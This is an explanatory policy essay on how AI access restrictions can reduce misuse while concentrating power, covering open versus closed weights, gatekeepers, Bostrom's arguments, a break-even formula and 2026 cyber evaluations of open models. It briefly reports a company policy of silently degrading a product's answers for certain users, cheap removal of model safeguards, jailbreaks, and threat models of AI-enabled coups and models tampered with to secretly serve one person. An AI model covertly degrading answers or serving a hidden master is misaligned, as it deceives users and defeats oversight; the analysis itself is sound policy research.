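# AI policies that reduce misuse but can concentrate power

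## Misuse, concentrated power and why one measure can affect them in opposite ways

Some AI policies try to protect the public by limiting who can use the most capable systems. One example would be a law requiring developers to keep every model above some level of capability closed. A *closed model* stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed provider, and users can only send it requests. A developer that releases a model with *open weights* lets anyone download its weights, the large file of numbers that makes up the trained model. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run and modify the model.

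Hillary Clinton, the former US secretary of state, would have reason to support it. She regards open models as a greater risk than equally powerful closed ones, according to the Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, which disagrees with her. The case for her view is clearest in biology. In 2026 scientists showed that AI models can design entirely new viruses, according to the host of RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). Those viruses infect bacteria, not people, but the result is still worrying. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted several attempts by scientists to use its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model* (2026). If the same people had run a downloaded model on their own machines, no company could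 have noticed.

Alex Gladstein, who trains activists in the use of AI with the Human Rights Foundation, would oppose the law. In the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, he imagines a dissident who has one night to plan a protest and needs an AI system's help. If she uses a closed model, the company can read her requests, a government can later demand them, and a spy or a rogue employee can steal them. She may not be able to use one at all, since closed services generally require a credit card from a bank they trust. Running a model on her own laptop avoids these problems. Gladstein is an advocate, and he concedes that models small enough for a phone are still too weak for the assistants that activists need. But his central claim about privacy is that whoever runs a closed model can see what people ask and can stop answering, and this is hard to dispute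 because the biosecurity case depends on it too.

So Clinton and Gladstein could agree on exactly how the law works and still reach opposite conclusions about it, because they fear different people. A measure undergoes a *sign flip* when its expected value changes from positive to negative as the feared actor changes.

### The two threat models

A *threat model* is a description of who or what could cause harm, and how. *Misuse* is the deliberate use of AI to cause serious harm, for example by a cyberattack or a biological weapon. People whose threat model starts with misuse usually have criminals, terrorists or hostile states in mind, and ask how many of them can obtain a capability.

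*Power concentration* means that a small group, in a state or a company, gains control that others can no longer check. Some writers use the term more broadly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, also counts growing inequality and the unequal distribution of AI's benefits. These are real concerns, but a company can become extremely rich while courts, competitors and voters still constrain it. An access rule that enriches such a company does a different kind of damage from one that frees it of those constraints. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls for roughly this distinction. It argues that concentration alone does not show that a catastrophe will follow, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. It adds that spreading capabilities widely is not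 automatically safe either, because powerful ones may then escape effective monitoring.

It also matters whether the small group is in a company or a government. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes corporate concentration to self-reinforcing advantages in data and computing, and state concentration to surveillance and automated administration. A measure can reduce one by increasing the other. Requiring a government licence for every release of a capable model, for example, moves the decision from the developer to an official. After Anthropic's disclosure, Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, objected that the country was relying on companies to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily, Common Dreams reported. Legislation would answer his objection, but someone whose main fear is an authoritarian government may consider it worse than the voluntary arrangement.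 The complaint that a measure concentrates power is therefore incomplete without an account of who gains power and who loses it.

Commercial and coercive power can also combine. One expert in the 2026 survey imagined the three largest AI companies accumulating a critical mass of data and then selling it to a government for surveillance. The companies' commercial power would then become the state's coercive power, and a rule that guards against only one kind of power would not address the link between them.

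### How a restriction creates a gatekeeper

Denying a capability to many people requires someone who can refuse them access, and that ability is a form of power. The *gatekeeper* is whoever a measure empowers to grant, refuse or withdraw access.

Software costs almost nothing to copy, so an AI capability will spread unless a gatekeeper controls something every user needs. Two such things are a model's weights and *compute*, the physical chips and data centres on which developers train and run models. The gatekeeper then needs information to tell a vaccine researcher from a terrorist. A *know-your-customer (KYC) rule*, borrowed from banking, requires a provider to verify who its customers are before serving them. *Monitoring* means recording and examining what they do afterwards. The gatekeeper must also be able to refuse applicants or cut off customers. Under *gated access*, only users whom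 a developer or government has approved can use a capable model.

These tools can be used against groups other than terrorists. A provider that can identify a criminal group among its customers and cut it off can do the same to a rival firm or an opposition party. The law may forbid this and employees may refuse to carry it out, but somebody has to build those checks on the provider separately from the restriction.

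*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how to give AI tools to cyber defenders before attackers get them, expects restricted access to reduce misuse significantly. It also warns that if only a few of the most capable and trusted companies and governments receive a model, leading states and frontier companies will rapidly pull ahead while independent researchers, small security firms and poorly funded defenders go without. These defenders are excluded because the gatekeeper cannot easily vouch for them, even though they pose no threat of misuse.

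A gatekeeper can use its control for more than the original purpose. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* recounts that Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently degrade its product's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski takes the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but he objects that the company assumed the decision was its own to make. The reversal offers some reassurance that outside criticism can work, but it depended on outsiders finding out about a policy designed to go unnoticed by the users it affected.

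Companies that act as gatekeepers also have a stake in whether access is restricted at all. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, said in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that he thinks many of the leading companies' safety views are sincere. These companies also face cheaper open-weight competitors and would benefit from restrictions on them. That does not show their warnings are wrong, but it makes a company's support for a restriction weaker evidence of the danger than a disinterested party's would be.

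### Early statements of the trade-off

When Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015, he said the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small set of people could hold an AI superpower. On that view, openness reduces both misuse and concentrated power, so the two aims don't conflict. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement within the AI safety community and called the fear of concentrating power over artificial general intelligence justified.

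The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the first extended treatment of the subject in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published in 2017 after a 2016 technical report. He distinguished the control problem, which is how to make advanced AI do what its designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to get those whom AI empowers to use it for the common good. He used "openness" to mean the prompt release of source code and scientific ideas. He argued that if every developer has the same algorithms, the race between them tightens, and no single developer is likely to get far enough ahead to monopolize the benefits. Openness therefore helps with one part of the political problem but makes the control problem worse, because a developer with a narrow lead cannot pause without losing it. If a safety mechanism takes six months to build after the rest of the system works,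 a developer with a year's lead can build it and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would be overtaken by someone less careful.

Bostrom's paper discusses misuse in terms of the balance between attack and defence. He imagines that biotechnology matures until engineering a destructive microorganism is cheap and protecting against it is prohibitively expensive. With many independent actors, someone eventually releases the organism, by accident, for blackmail or in war. He therefore distinguishes between a small group taking control of the future, which most people would want to prevent, and the world acquiring a single coordinated decision-making body. He calls this body a singleton, and it could in principle represent everybody. Openness makes both outcomes less likely. Bostrom judges that, for someone aiming to minimize existential risk, the net effect of openness on the political problem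 seems negative.

Bostrom was also unsure whom openness would favour. Once algorithms are public, who leads depends more on computing power, which is distributed much like existing wealth and is somewhat easier for governments to control than an algorithmic breakthrough inside a closed laboratory. But if only one last idea is missing, a small group that finds it can combine it with the published work and win. Openness about capabilities makes it easier for a government to see when to nationalize a leading project, although openness about code leaves it less to seize. These conclusions apply only partly to open weights. Someone who has published code must still pay to train a model, whereas someone who has published weights already has the finished model, so the effect on misuse is more direct than in the case Bostrom analysed.

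In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin, Clark and colleagues (2018) suggested that trusted organizations might share some offensive cybersecurity research among themselves to find vulnerabilities, where wider distribution would be harmful. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 over concerns about malicious use, and prominent researchers attacked the decision as futile or as a publicity stunt.

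Whittlestone and Ovadya's *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019), written after that dispute, is the clearest early statement of how one measure can reduce misuse but concentrate power. They noticed that the Montréal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, calls for restricting dissemination where misuse endangers public safety but also for keeping research open to all, and that these demands conflict. Openness can give malicious actors a dangerous capability, while restriction can give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control. They argued that which danger weighs more depends on how large a person believes each risk is, whether restriction works when another group may release the same thing, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. Delay can be worthwhile even if release is inevitable, provided that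 someone uses the time to build defences.

They propose that established procedures and institutions govern decisions to withhold research, so that laboratories cannot use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. In the companion paper, *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019), Ovadya and Whittlestone accept that cautious release always reduces openness to some degree, but point out that openness has several aspects and that caution need not conflict with all of them. Both papers are conceptual and estimate neither risk, so they offer no way to tell which risk is greater in a given case.

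Later in 2019 Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, considered the most extreme form of the misuse threat. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing illegal acts, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall in world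 output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The risk of misuse grows with the number of people who hold a destructive capability. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of using it. The chance that at least one does so is about 0.5 per cent with five holders and about 63 per cent with a thousand. Deterrence fails against people who accept their own destruction, and so does restricting materials if the ingredients are already everywhere. Bostrom argues that this leaves surveillance good enough to catch preparations in progress. He sketched a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software flags suspicious behaviour. He estimated that it would cost about $140 per person a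 year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Since a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning, the system would have to exist beforehand, perhaps on standby.

Bostrom called the danger of such a standby system "turnkey totalitarianism". A government with no intention of oppressing anyone builds the apparatus, and a later government, or a faction within the current one, can then use it for oppression. He suggested designs under which several independent parties must consent before the system operates and each official sees only the information that a task requires, but he left open how likely anyone was to achieve this in practice. He also replied that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic, and that some added risk of totalitarianism could be worth accepting. How strong that reply is depends on how probable the black ball is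 and whether narrower measures would be enough. Bostrom recommended starting with narrower measures, such as stricter know-your-customer (KYC) rules for suppliers of biotechnology. He also conceded that, as far as the hypothesis alone is concerned, the rise of one superpower able to impose its will on everyone else in an emergency would theoretically suffice. That outcome is close to the catastrophe feared by people who worry about concentrated power, which shows how far the two threat models can diverge.

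### When the gatekeeper is the one who misuses AI

The two threat models overlap because a gatekeeper can also misuse the capability it controls. A government that keeps an offensive cyber capability from everyone else can turn it on its opponents, and an employee with privileged access can do so without the government's or the company's consent, a possibility discussed in later work on AI-enabled coups. Bostrom cites a precedent involving closely guarded nuclear weapons. At one point during the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the coup's leaders held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. Cutting the number of holders from a thousand to five lowers the risk of misuse by less than it would if each holder's chance of doing harm stayed the same. A holder with few rivals has less to fear from retaliation, and the victims, who are also denied the capability,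 have less to defend themselves with.

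## How to score a measure under both threat models

Clinton and Gladstein each count only one side of the law's effects. To compare their verdicts, an analyst has to estimate, in the same units, how much misuse a measure prevents and how much it concentrates power. Most of these estimates will be rough, but they are still useful because they show whether two people disagree about how large the dangers are or about what the measure would do.

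### The steps

An invented measure will serve as the example: a government allows only approved laboratories to use AI models that can design viruses.

1. Name the actors who lose the capability. "Terrorists" is too vague, because a lone amateur and a state weapons programme have very different skills and budgets. The amateur loses a lot under this rule. The state programme employs its own virologists and loses little. A university group that fails to get approval also belongs on the list, although it threatens nobody.
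2. Name the gatekeeper. Here it is the agency that approves laboratories, together with the companies that run the models. The nominal gatekeeper may not have the last word. In 2026 the US government used its export-control powers to restrict access to two Anthropic models after concerns about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were not US persons, so it had to restrict access for everyone, according to *thoughts on governing catastrophic ai misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.
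3. State what would happen without the measure. If anyone will be able to download a similar model in six months, the rule buys six months. If companies already refuse to design viruses for strangers, the rule adds only what their refusals miss.
4. Estimate the share of misuse risk that the measure removes. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* recommends looking at the "Misuse Chain", the specific steps that a misuse must go through to cause harm. An attacker must design the virus, obtain its genetic material, grow it and release it. A rule about design achieves little if he can get a design elsewhere, or if suppliers of genetic material would have caught him anyway.
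5. Estimate the added risk from concentrated power. Only the power that the rule adds counts, and the agency and the companies had some before.
6. Ask whether anyone can reverse the measure. A government can widen access later, but officials and companies that benefit from a restriction may be able to block its repeal.
7. Check who could capture the gatekeeper. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that powerful actors, including companies, may try to use state authority for their own ends, for example through regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. If a future president could order the agency to approve only friendly laboratories, the estimate in step 5 has to include that possibility.

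### The break-even formula

Let M be the expected loss from misuse without the measure, meaning its probability multiplied by its severity. Let C be the expected loss from concentrated power, again without the measure. The measure removes a share m of M and raises C by a proportion c. The two losses therefore change from M and C to (1 − m)M and (1 + c)C, and the net value of the measure is the difference between the old total and the new one:

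net value = mM − cC

This is zero when M/C = c/m. The measure does more good than harm if M/C is higher than c/m, and more harm than good if it is lower. The ratio c/m describes the measure, while M/C describes how dangerous a person thinks the world is.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a measure cuts misuse risk by 10 per cent (m) and raises concentration risk by 10 per cent (c), and that the two catastrophes are equally bad. Someone who puts the risk of misuse at 3 per cent and the risk of concentration at 1 per cent expects the measure to remove 0.3 percentage points of risk and add 0.1, a net reduction of 0.2 points. Someone who swaps the two risks expects it to remove 0.1 and add 0.3, a net increase of 0.2 points. The break-even ratio of misuse risk to concentration risk is 1, because m and c are equal, and the first person's ratio is above it while the second's is below.

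Equal percentage changes in the two risks don't cancel out, because the risks are different sizes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same point by noting that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Some real estimates exist, though nobody made them for this purpose. For misuse, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza, and fell back to 0.4 per cent if safeguards were also in place. On those medians, the safeguards remove 0.85 of the 1.25 percentage points, so m is about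 68 per cent. But the experts judged closed weights, protection against jailbreaks and screening of synthetic DNA orders together, so the figures do not show how much closed weights contribute on their own.

For concentration, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought guessed in the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next 30 years is about 10 per cent, against about 2 per cent without AI. Spread evenly, 10 per cent over 30 years is about 0.35 per cent a year. If a coup and an epidemic were equally bad, the safeguards would have to raise the risk of a coup by about 240 per cent before they did more harm than good. If a coup were ten times as bad, a rise of 24 per cent would be enough.

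I would not use that arithmetic to decide anything.

The experts were answering a hypothetical question. Davidson was guessing about one country, and he expects the danger to be greatest during a transitional period rather than evenly spread. Their numbers still show how much depends on the judgement of severity, which neither source provides.

Estimates of M also change with new evidence. Most of the institute's experts thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. A later randomized trial tested whether access to language models improved people's laboratory skills, and most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of outbreak risk after seeing the results, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.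 They also thought that even a fivefold improvement in such a trial would correspond to only a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak, so a laboratory result does not translate directly into M.

### How much misuse the measure removes

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the most careful method for estimating m. The method assesses *marginal risk*, the risk that open models add beyond what closed models or older tools such as web search already allow. It has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and the attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then examines the evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easy the added risk is to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions behind the answer.

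Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They stress that the gaps leave these studies insufficient to show that open models increase the risk, but don't make them wrong. They then worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models let non-experts produce pictures of a specific person and the safeguards are easy to remove. The first judgment describes the models of early 2024 and assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, so relying on it today requires checking that assumption again.

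A measure's score depends heavily on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists several that a developer might choose, including human performance, the state of the world in an earlier year and the developer's own previous model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. Against a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available, each new model can look safe while the total risk climbs. If each of ten releases adds 5 per cent to the risk left by the one before, the total rises by 63 per cent. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers a post-AI baseline especially bad policy for open weights, because published weights, unlike a closed model, can't be withdrawn.

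It helps to use different baselines for M and m. M should be the whole expected loss, however it built up. To score m, the analyst needs to know what attackers could obtain without the measure, including other companies' models. A rule that binds one developer may have a very small m because attackers switch to a competitor, while the same rule applied to every developer has a large one. If each company scores only its own restraint, they can all conclude that restraint is pointless.

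### How much power the measure adds

Kapoor and colleagues say their framework is not enough to decide on a release, because it cannot weigh the marginal benefits of openness against the marginal risk. One benefit they list is that open models spread the power to decide what model behaviour is acceptable. Applying their question to c means asking how much control the gatekeeper gains beyond what it would have had anyway, which brings part of that benefit into the calculation.

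The same six steps work with small changes. The analyst names who gains control and how they might abuse it, then describes how concentrated power already is and which courts, rivals, employees or voters check it. The analyst then assesses the evidence that the measure adds to that concentration and how easy it would be to add new checks, and states the assumptions.

This can make c smaller than critics of a restriction expect. The Effective Altruism Forum post notes that access to a model's weights may matter little to people who cannot afford the compute to run it at a useful scale. If a few companies can run far better closed models on far more chips, their power comes mainly from those chips and models, and banning a weaker open model adds little to it. For some measures, c is close to zero from the start. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of requiring developers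 to register a system with the government once its cost or compute passes a threshold, and describes the downside as practically negligible.

It can also make c larger. In 2024 *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* described control over computation as fairly widely distributed, so a central authority over large data centres would have gained control that nobody held before. Small increases in concentration can also add up, just as small increases in misuse risk can. A person who compares each new power only with what the government had a year earlier will never find a large c, even if the total increase is large.

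Evidence for c is thinner than evidence for m. When asked what to watch, Davidson admitted he did not have an amazing answer, but he suggested the capability gap between the leading companies, the gap between them and open models, how widely companies share their best systems, how far governments and armies have automated their work, and how much legislators and courts can see of all this. None of these indicators converts into a percentage, so an honest estimate of c is usually a wide range.

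### Where the formula misleads

The first problem is severity, which the invented example assumed was equal for the two catastrophes. If a lasting dictatorship is three times as bad as the misuse catastrophe, the person who had gained 0.2 points now breaks even, because the 0.1-point rise in concentration risk counts three times as much. Severity also varies within each category, so an analyst who uses a single figure for C is assuming a particular kind of takeover. Davidson, for example, thinks a takeover by ten people would be less bad than a takeover by one, since ten people have to compromise with each other.

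The formula also treats the two risks as separate, but they are connected. A gatekeeper can misuse the capability, and the analyst must count that harm only once, either as a smaller m or as a larger c. Preventing an attack may also prevent the crackdown that would have followed it. According to the forum post, a government that intervened abruptly over a cyber jailbreak can be expected to do so again over a stronger biological threat. If so, a measure that stops the attack has a lower c than it first appears. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on global problems, says in *Extreme power concentration* that a single holder of dangerous capabilities would make catastrophic misuse much less likely, but that the struggle to become that holder could make everyone involved more reckless. The organisation thinks it is unclear whether concentration makes the other risks from AI better or worse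 overall.

All four quantities change over time. A capability that starts with one company usually gets cheaper, and other developers catch up. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, arguing that nobody can control a technology whose cost falls more than a hundredfold in five years. The paper finds this too deterministic, since people still decide whether safeguards arrive in time. Falling costs do shrink m, however. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that misuse risk is 3 per cent a year and concentration risk 1 per cent, m starts at 10 per cent and halves every year, and c stays at 10 per cent. The measure lowers total risk by 0.2 percentage points in the first year and 0.05 in the second, then raises it by 0.025 in the third. The best policy is to adopt the measure and end it after two years, which is possible only if the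 gatekeeper gives up its power on schedule.

Irreversible harms need separate treatment. Suppose one risk is 3 per cent and the other is 1 per cent, either is equally likely to be the larger, and evidence will soon show which is. A permanent measure has an expected value of zero. If the government can repeal the measure once the evidence arrives, it keeps the gain of 0.2 points in one case and avoids most of the loss in the other, so the expected value is close to 0.1 points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this difficulty an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

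The forum post concludes that restrictions should be stricter where a release is harder to reverse, so publishing weights should meet a higher standard than offering access through a company's servers. This is sound for misuse, but extreme concentration of power may be just as permanent. 80,000 Hours argues that if AI does most economic and military work, strikes and uprisings lose their force, and a government run by AI systems could preserve a dictator's values after his death. So a restriction is the cautious choice only as long as people other than those who control access can still end it.

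### Telling a sign flip from other problems

People often describe a measure as good for safety and bad for freedom when it has a simpler problem. Subtracting a term K for ordinary drawbacks, such as lost research, separates these cases. The net value is then mM − cC − K. The table scores four invented measures, in percentage points, for three people with different views of the risks.

| Measure | Misuse 3%, concentration 1% | Both 3% | Misuse 1%, concentration 3% |
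| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True sign flip (m = 10%, c = 10%, K = 0) | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Merely costly (m = 10%, c = 0, K = 0.2) | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Does not work (m = 0, c = 10%, K = 0) | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Sign unknown (m = 10%, c from −10% to +40%, K = 0) | −0.1 to +0.4 | −0.9 to +0.6 | −1.1 to +0.4 |

The merely costly measure is the easiest to confuse with a sign flip, because its score also turns negative in the last column. But its score doesn't change in the middle column, where the fear of concentration rises from 1 to 3 per cent and the fear of misuse stays the same. The last person rejects the measure because it prevents too little misuse to justify the burden it imposes, and a lighter burden could change that person's mind. GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* acknowledges that restrictions on capabilities almost always hinder some beneficial uses, but still supports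 them for certain high-risk systems. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* calls this problem the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" and considers a restriction warranted when the potential harm is high, other interventions are insufficient and a targeted intervention is available.

A measure that does not work scores badly with everyone, however much they fear misuse. For example, Kapoor and colleagues point out that many of the models people use to make sexual images without consent can run on a phone or a laptop. Stopping the spread of these models is therefore generally not feasible, although it is feasible to act against specially tailored versions and against distribution of the images. Two people may argue about banning the spread of such models as though they had different values, when one of them has overestimated m.

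When the sign of c is unknown, even someone who has settled on M and C cannot say whether the measure helps. Security inside AI companies looked like such a case. Better protection against theft slows the spread of capabilities, which concentrates power somewhat, but it also makes it harder for an insider to tamper with a model so that it secretly serves one person. 80,000 Hours expects the second effect to be larger, which would make c negative and the measure good under both threat models. If that estimate is wrong, the measure could have a true sign flip, and finding out which is the case requires better evidence about c.

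## Deciding whether to restrict open model weights

Clinton and Gladstein would disagree about a law that kept every capable model closed. Such a law is the most sweeping of several rules a government could write about open weights, and the narrower ones score quite differently. Much of the argument in 2026 was about the narrower rules, especially those aimed at Chinese models.

### What a government could restrict

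A full ban forbids developers from publishing the weights of any model above some low floor. A licensing rule lets them publish a model once an official approves it, which gives the official control over every release. A capability threshold leaves most models unrestricted and blocks publication only of those that testing shows to be dangerous, for instance because they give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Whoever writes and runs the test then controls which models are blocked. Import and hosting limits apply to users instead of developers. They can bar domestic companies from using a given foreign model, or data centres from offering it to customers. A government can also leave publication unrestricted and prosecute people who misuse a model.

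The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. It gives the developer of such a model extra duties but does not ban publication of the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that thresholds based on training operations miss people who remove a model's safeguards, because doing so takes almost no computing. These thresholds may also miss small models that run on ordinary hardware.

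US proposals have mostly concerned Chinese models. In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed cutting off imports of Chinese AI technology. In the summer of 2026, the White House was leaning towards banning particular Chinese models rather than imposing a blanket ban, according to a New York Times report summarized in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

A ban on using a model is harder to write than a ban on publishing one. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks whether it would cover a US company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, a version that a US startup has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Officials would have to inspect private computers to cover the first case, define how much modification makes a new model to cover the second, and get help from foreign governments to cover the third. Tridgell,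 Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether anyone could implement a ban at all. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. A hosting company is a plausible chokepoint, but policing hard drives in people's homes would require surveillance that concentrates power considerably.

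### What an attacker gains from published weights

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists what a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, repair safeguards as people find holes in them, ban customers and withdraw the model. After publication, the developer permanently loses these options because others can copy the weights and run the model on private machines. They can also remove the safeguards trained into it.

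Gomes cites experiments in which researchers did this cheaply and within minutes. He adds that they also succeeded with a closed model whose provider let customers adapt it, so restricting weights prevents only one way of doing it. That is true, but the provider of a closed model can inspect its adaptation service or shut it down, whereas nobody can monitor or stop the adaptation of weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

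A developer who wants to know how dangerous a release is therefore has to test the model after modifying it as an attacker would. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes training versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. These versions still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company placed below its "High" level of danger in both fields. In biology, they may have done slightly better than existing open models. OpenAI counted both results in favour of release.

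The second comparison uses a post-AI baseline, so it cannot rule out a gradual rise in the total risk. The exercise was also voluntary. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares rules in several jurisdictions, finds that developers have no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish a model. Özcan concludes in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that every new open model is an uncontrolled experiment on the public.

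Open models have become much stronger since gpt-oss. In July 2026 the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In the first, models had to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model for cyber tasks, scored 24 per cent. The leading US models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They also achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker hijack the target, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 never achieved it.

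In the second test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. Real networks would often be harder to attack, since the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

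These scores probably understate how much Kimi K3 adds to what a criminal can do. The testers switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards were on and never stopped it from attempting an attack. A criminal who opens an account with a US company faces the safeguards, so he has to choose between a weaker model that helps and a stronger one that often refuses. For some tasks he will do better with the weaker model, which may also be cheaper. By AISI's figures, one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another Chinese open model.

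All of this evidence concerns cyberattacks, and AISI warns against using it to draw conclusions about other capabilities. The gpt-oss tests did cover biology, but that model dates from 2025. So public evidence on today's open models is most limited in biology, where the case for restriction is strongest.

### How much time a restriction buys

An *adaptation buffer* is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, during which defenders can prepare. Closed models usually gain a new capability before open models do, so there is usually some buffer even without a law.

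Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. In July, AISI put the lag in cyber capability at four to seven months. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of February on short tasks, but only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the simulated networks. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag seems to have shrunk. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, the long end of AISI's July range.

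Such figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones that developers cannot train for, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that tests could overstate the gap, because outside companies that host open models may run them badly and make them look weaker than they are. AISI adds that its result does not predict whether open models will soon match the unusually large jump in cyber capability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Four to eight months is a reasonable working range for the lag, though it is unlikely to stay constant.

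To see what a restriction adds to this, suppose that defenders need A months after a capability first appears to protect themselves against it, and that open models catch up after L months. The public is then exposed for A − L months. A restriction that holds open models back by a further d months removes d/(A − L) of the exposure. If a share s of misuse risk runs through open models, and the danger stays constant during the exposed months, the share of misuse risk that the restriction removes is

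m = s × d / (A − L)

If A is 24 months, L is 6, d is 12 and s is one half (all invented values), m is 0.5 × 12/18, or about 33 per cent.

For a law that binds only US developers, d is close to zero, because a US ban on publishing weights would leave Chinese models available to terrorists in the US. The strongest open models have come from Chinese companies since 2025, as the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* describes. In mid-July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked fourth among all models on one widely used index, and the leading models with weights already online were also Chinese.

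Barring US businesses from using Chinese models would not help much either. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in July 2026 that the people who would carry out an attack are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. The ban would burden the legitimate businesses instead. Nearly half of startup founders in one survey used open models in their products, according to a letter, quoted by the Atlantic Council, from the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that a ban would invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate.

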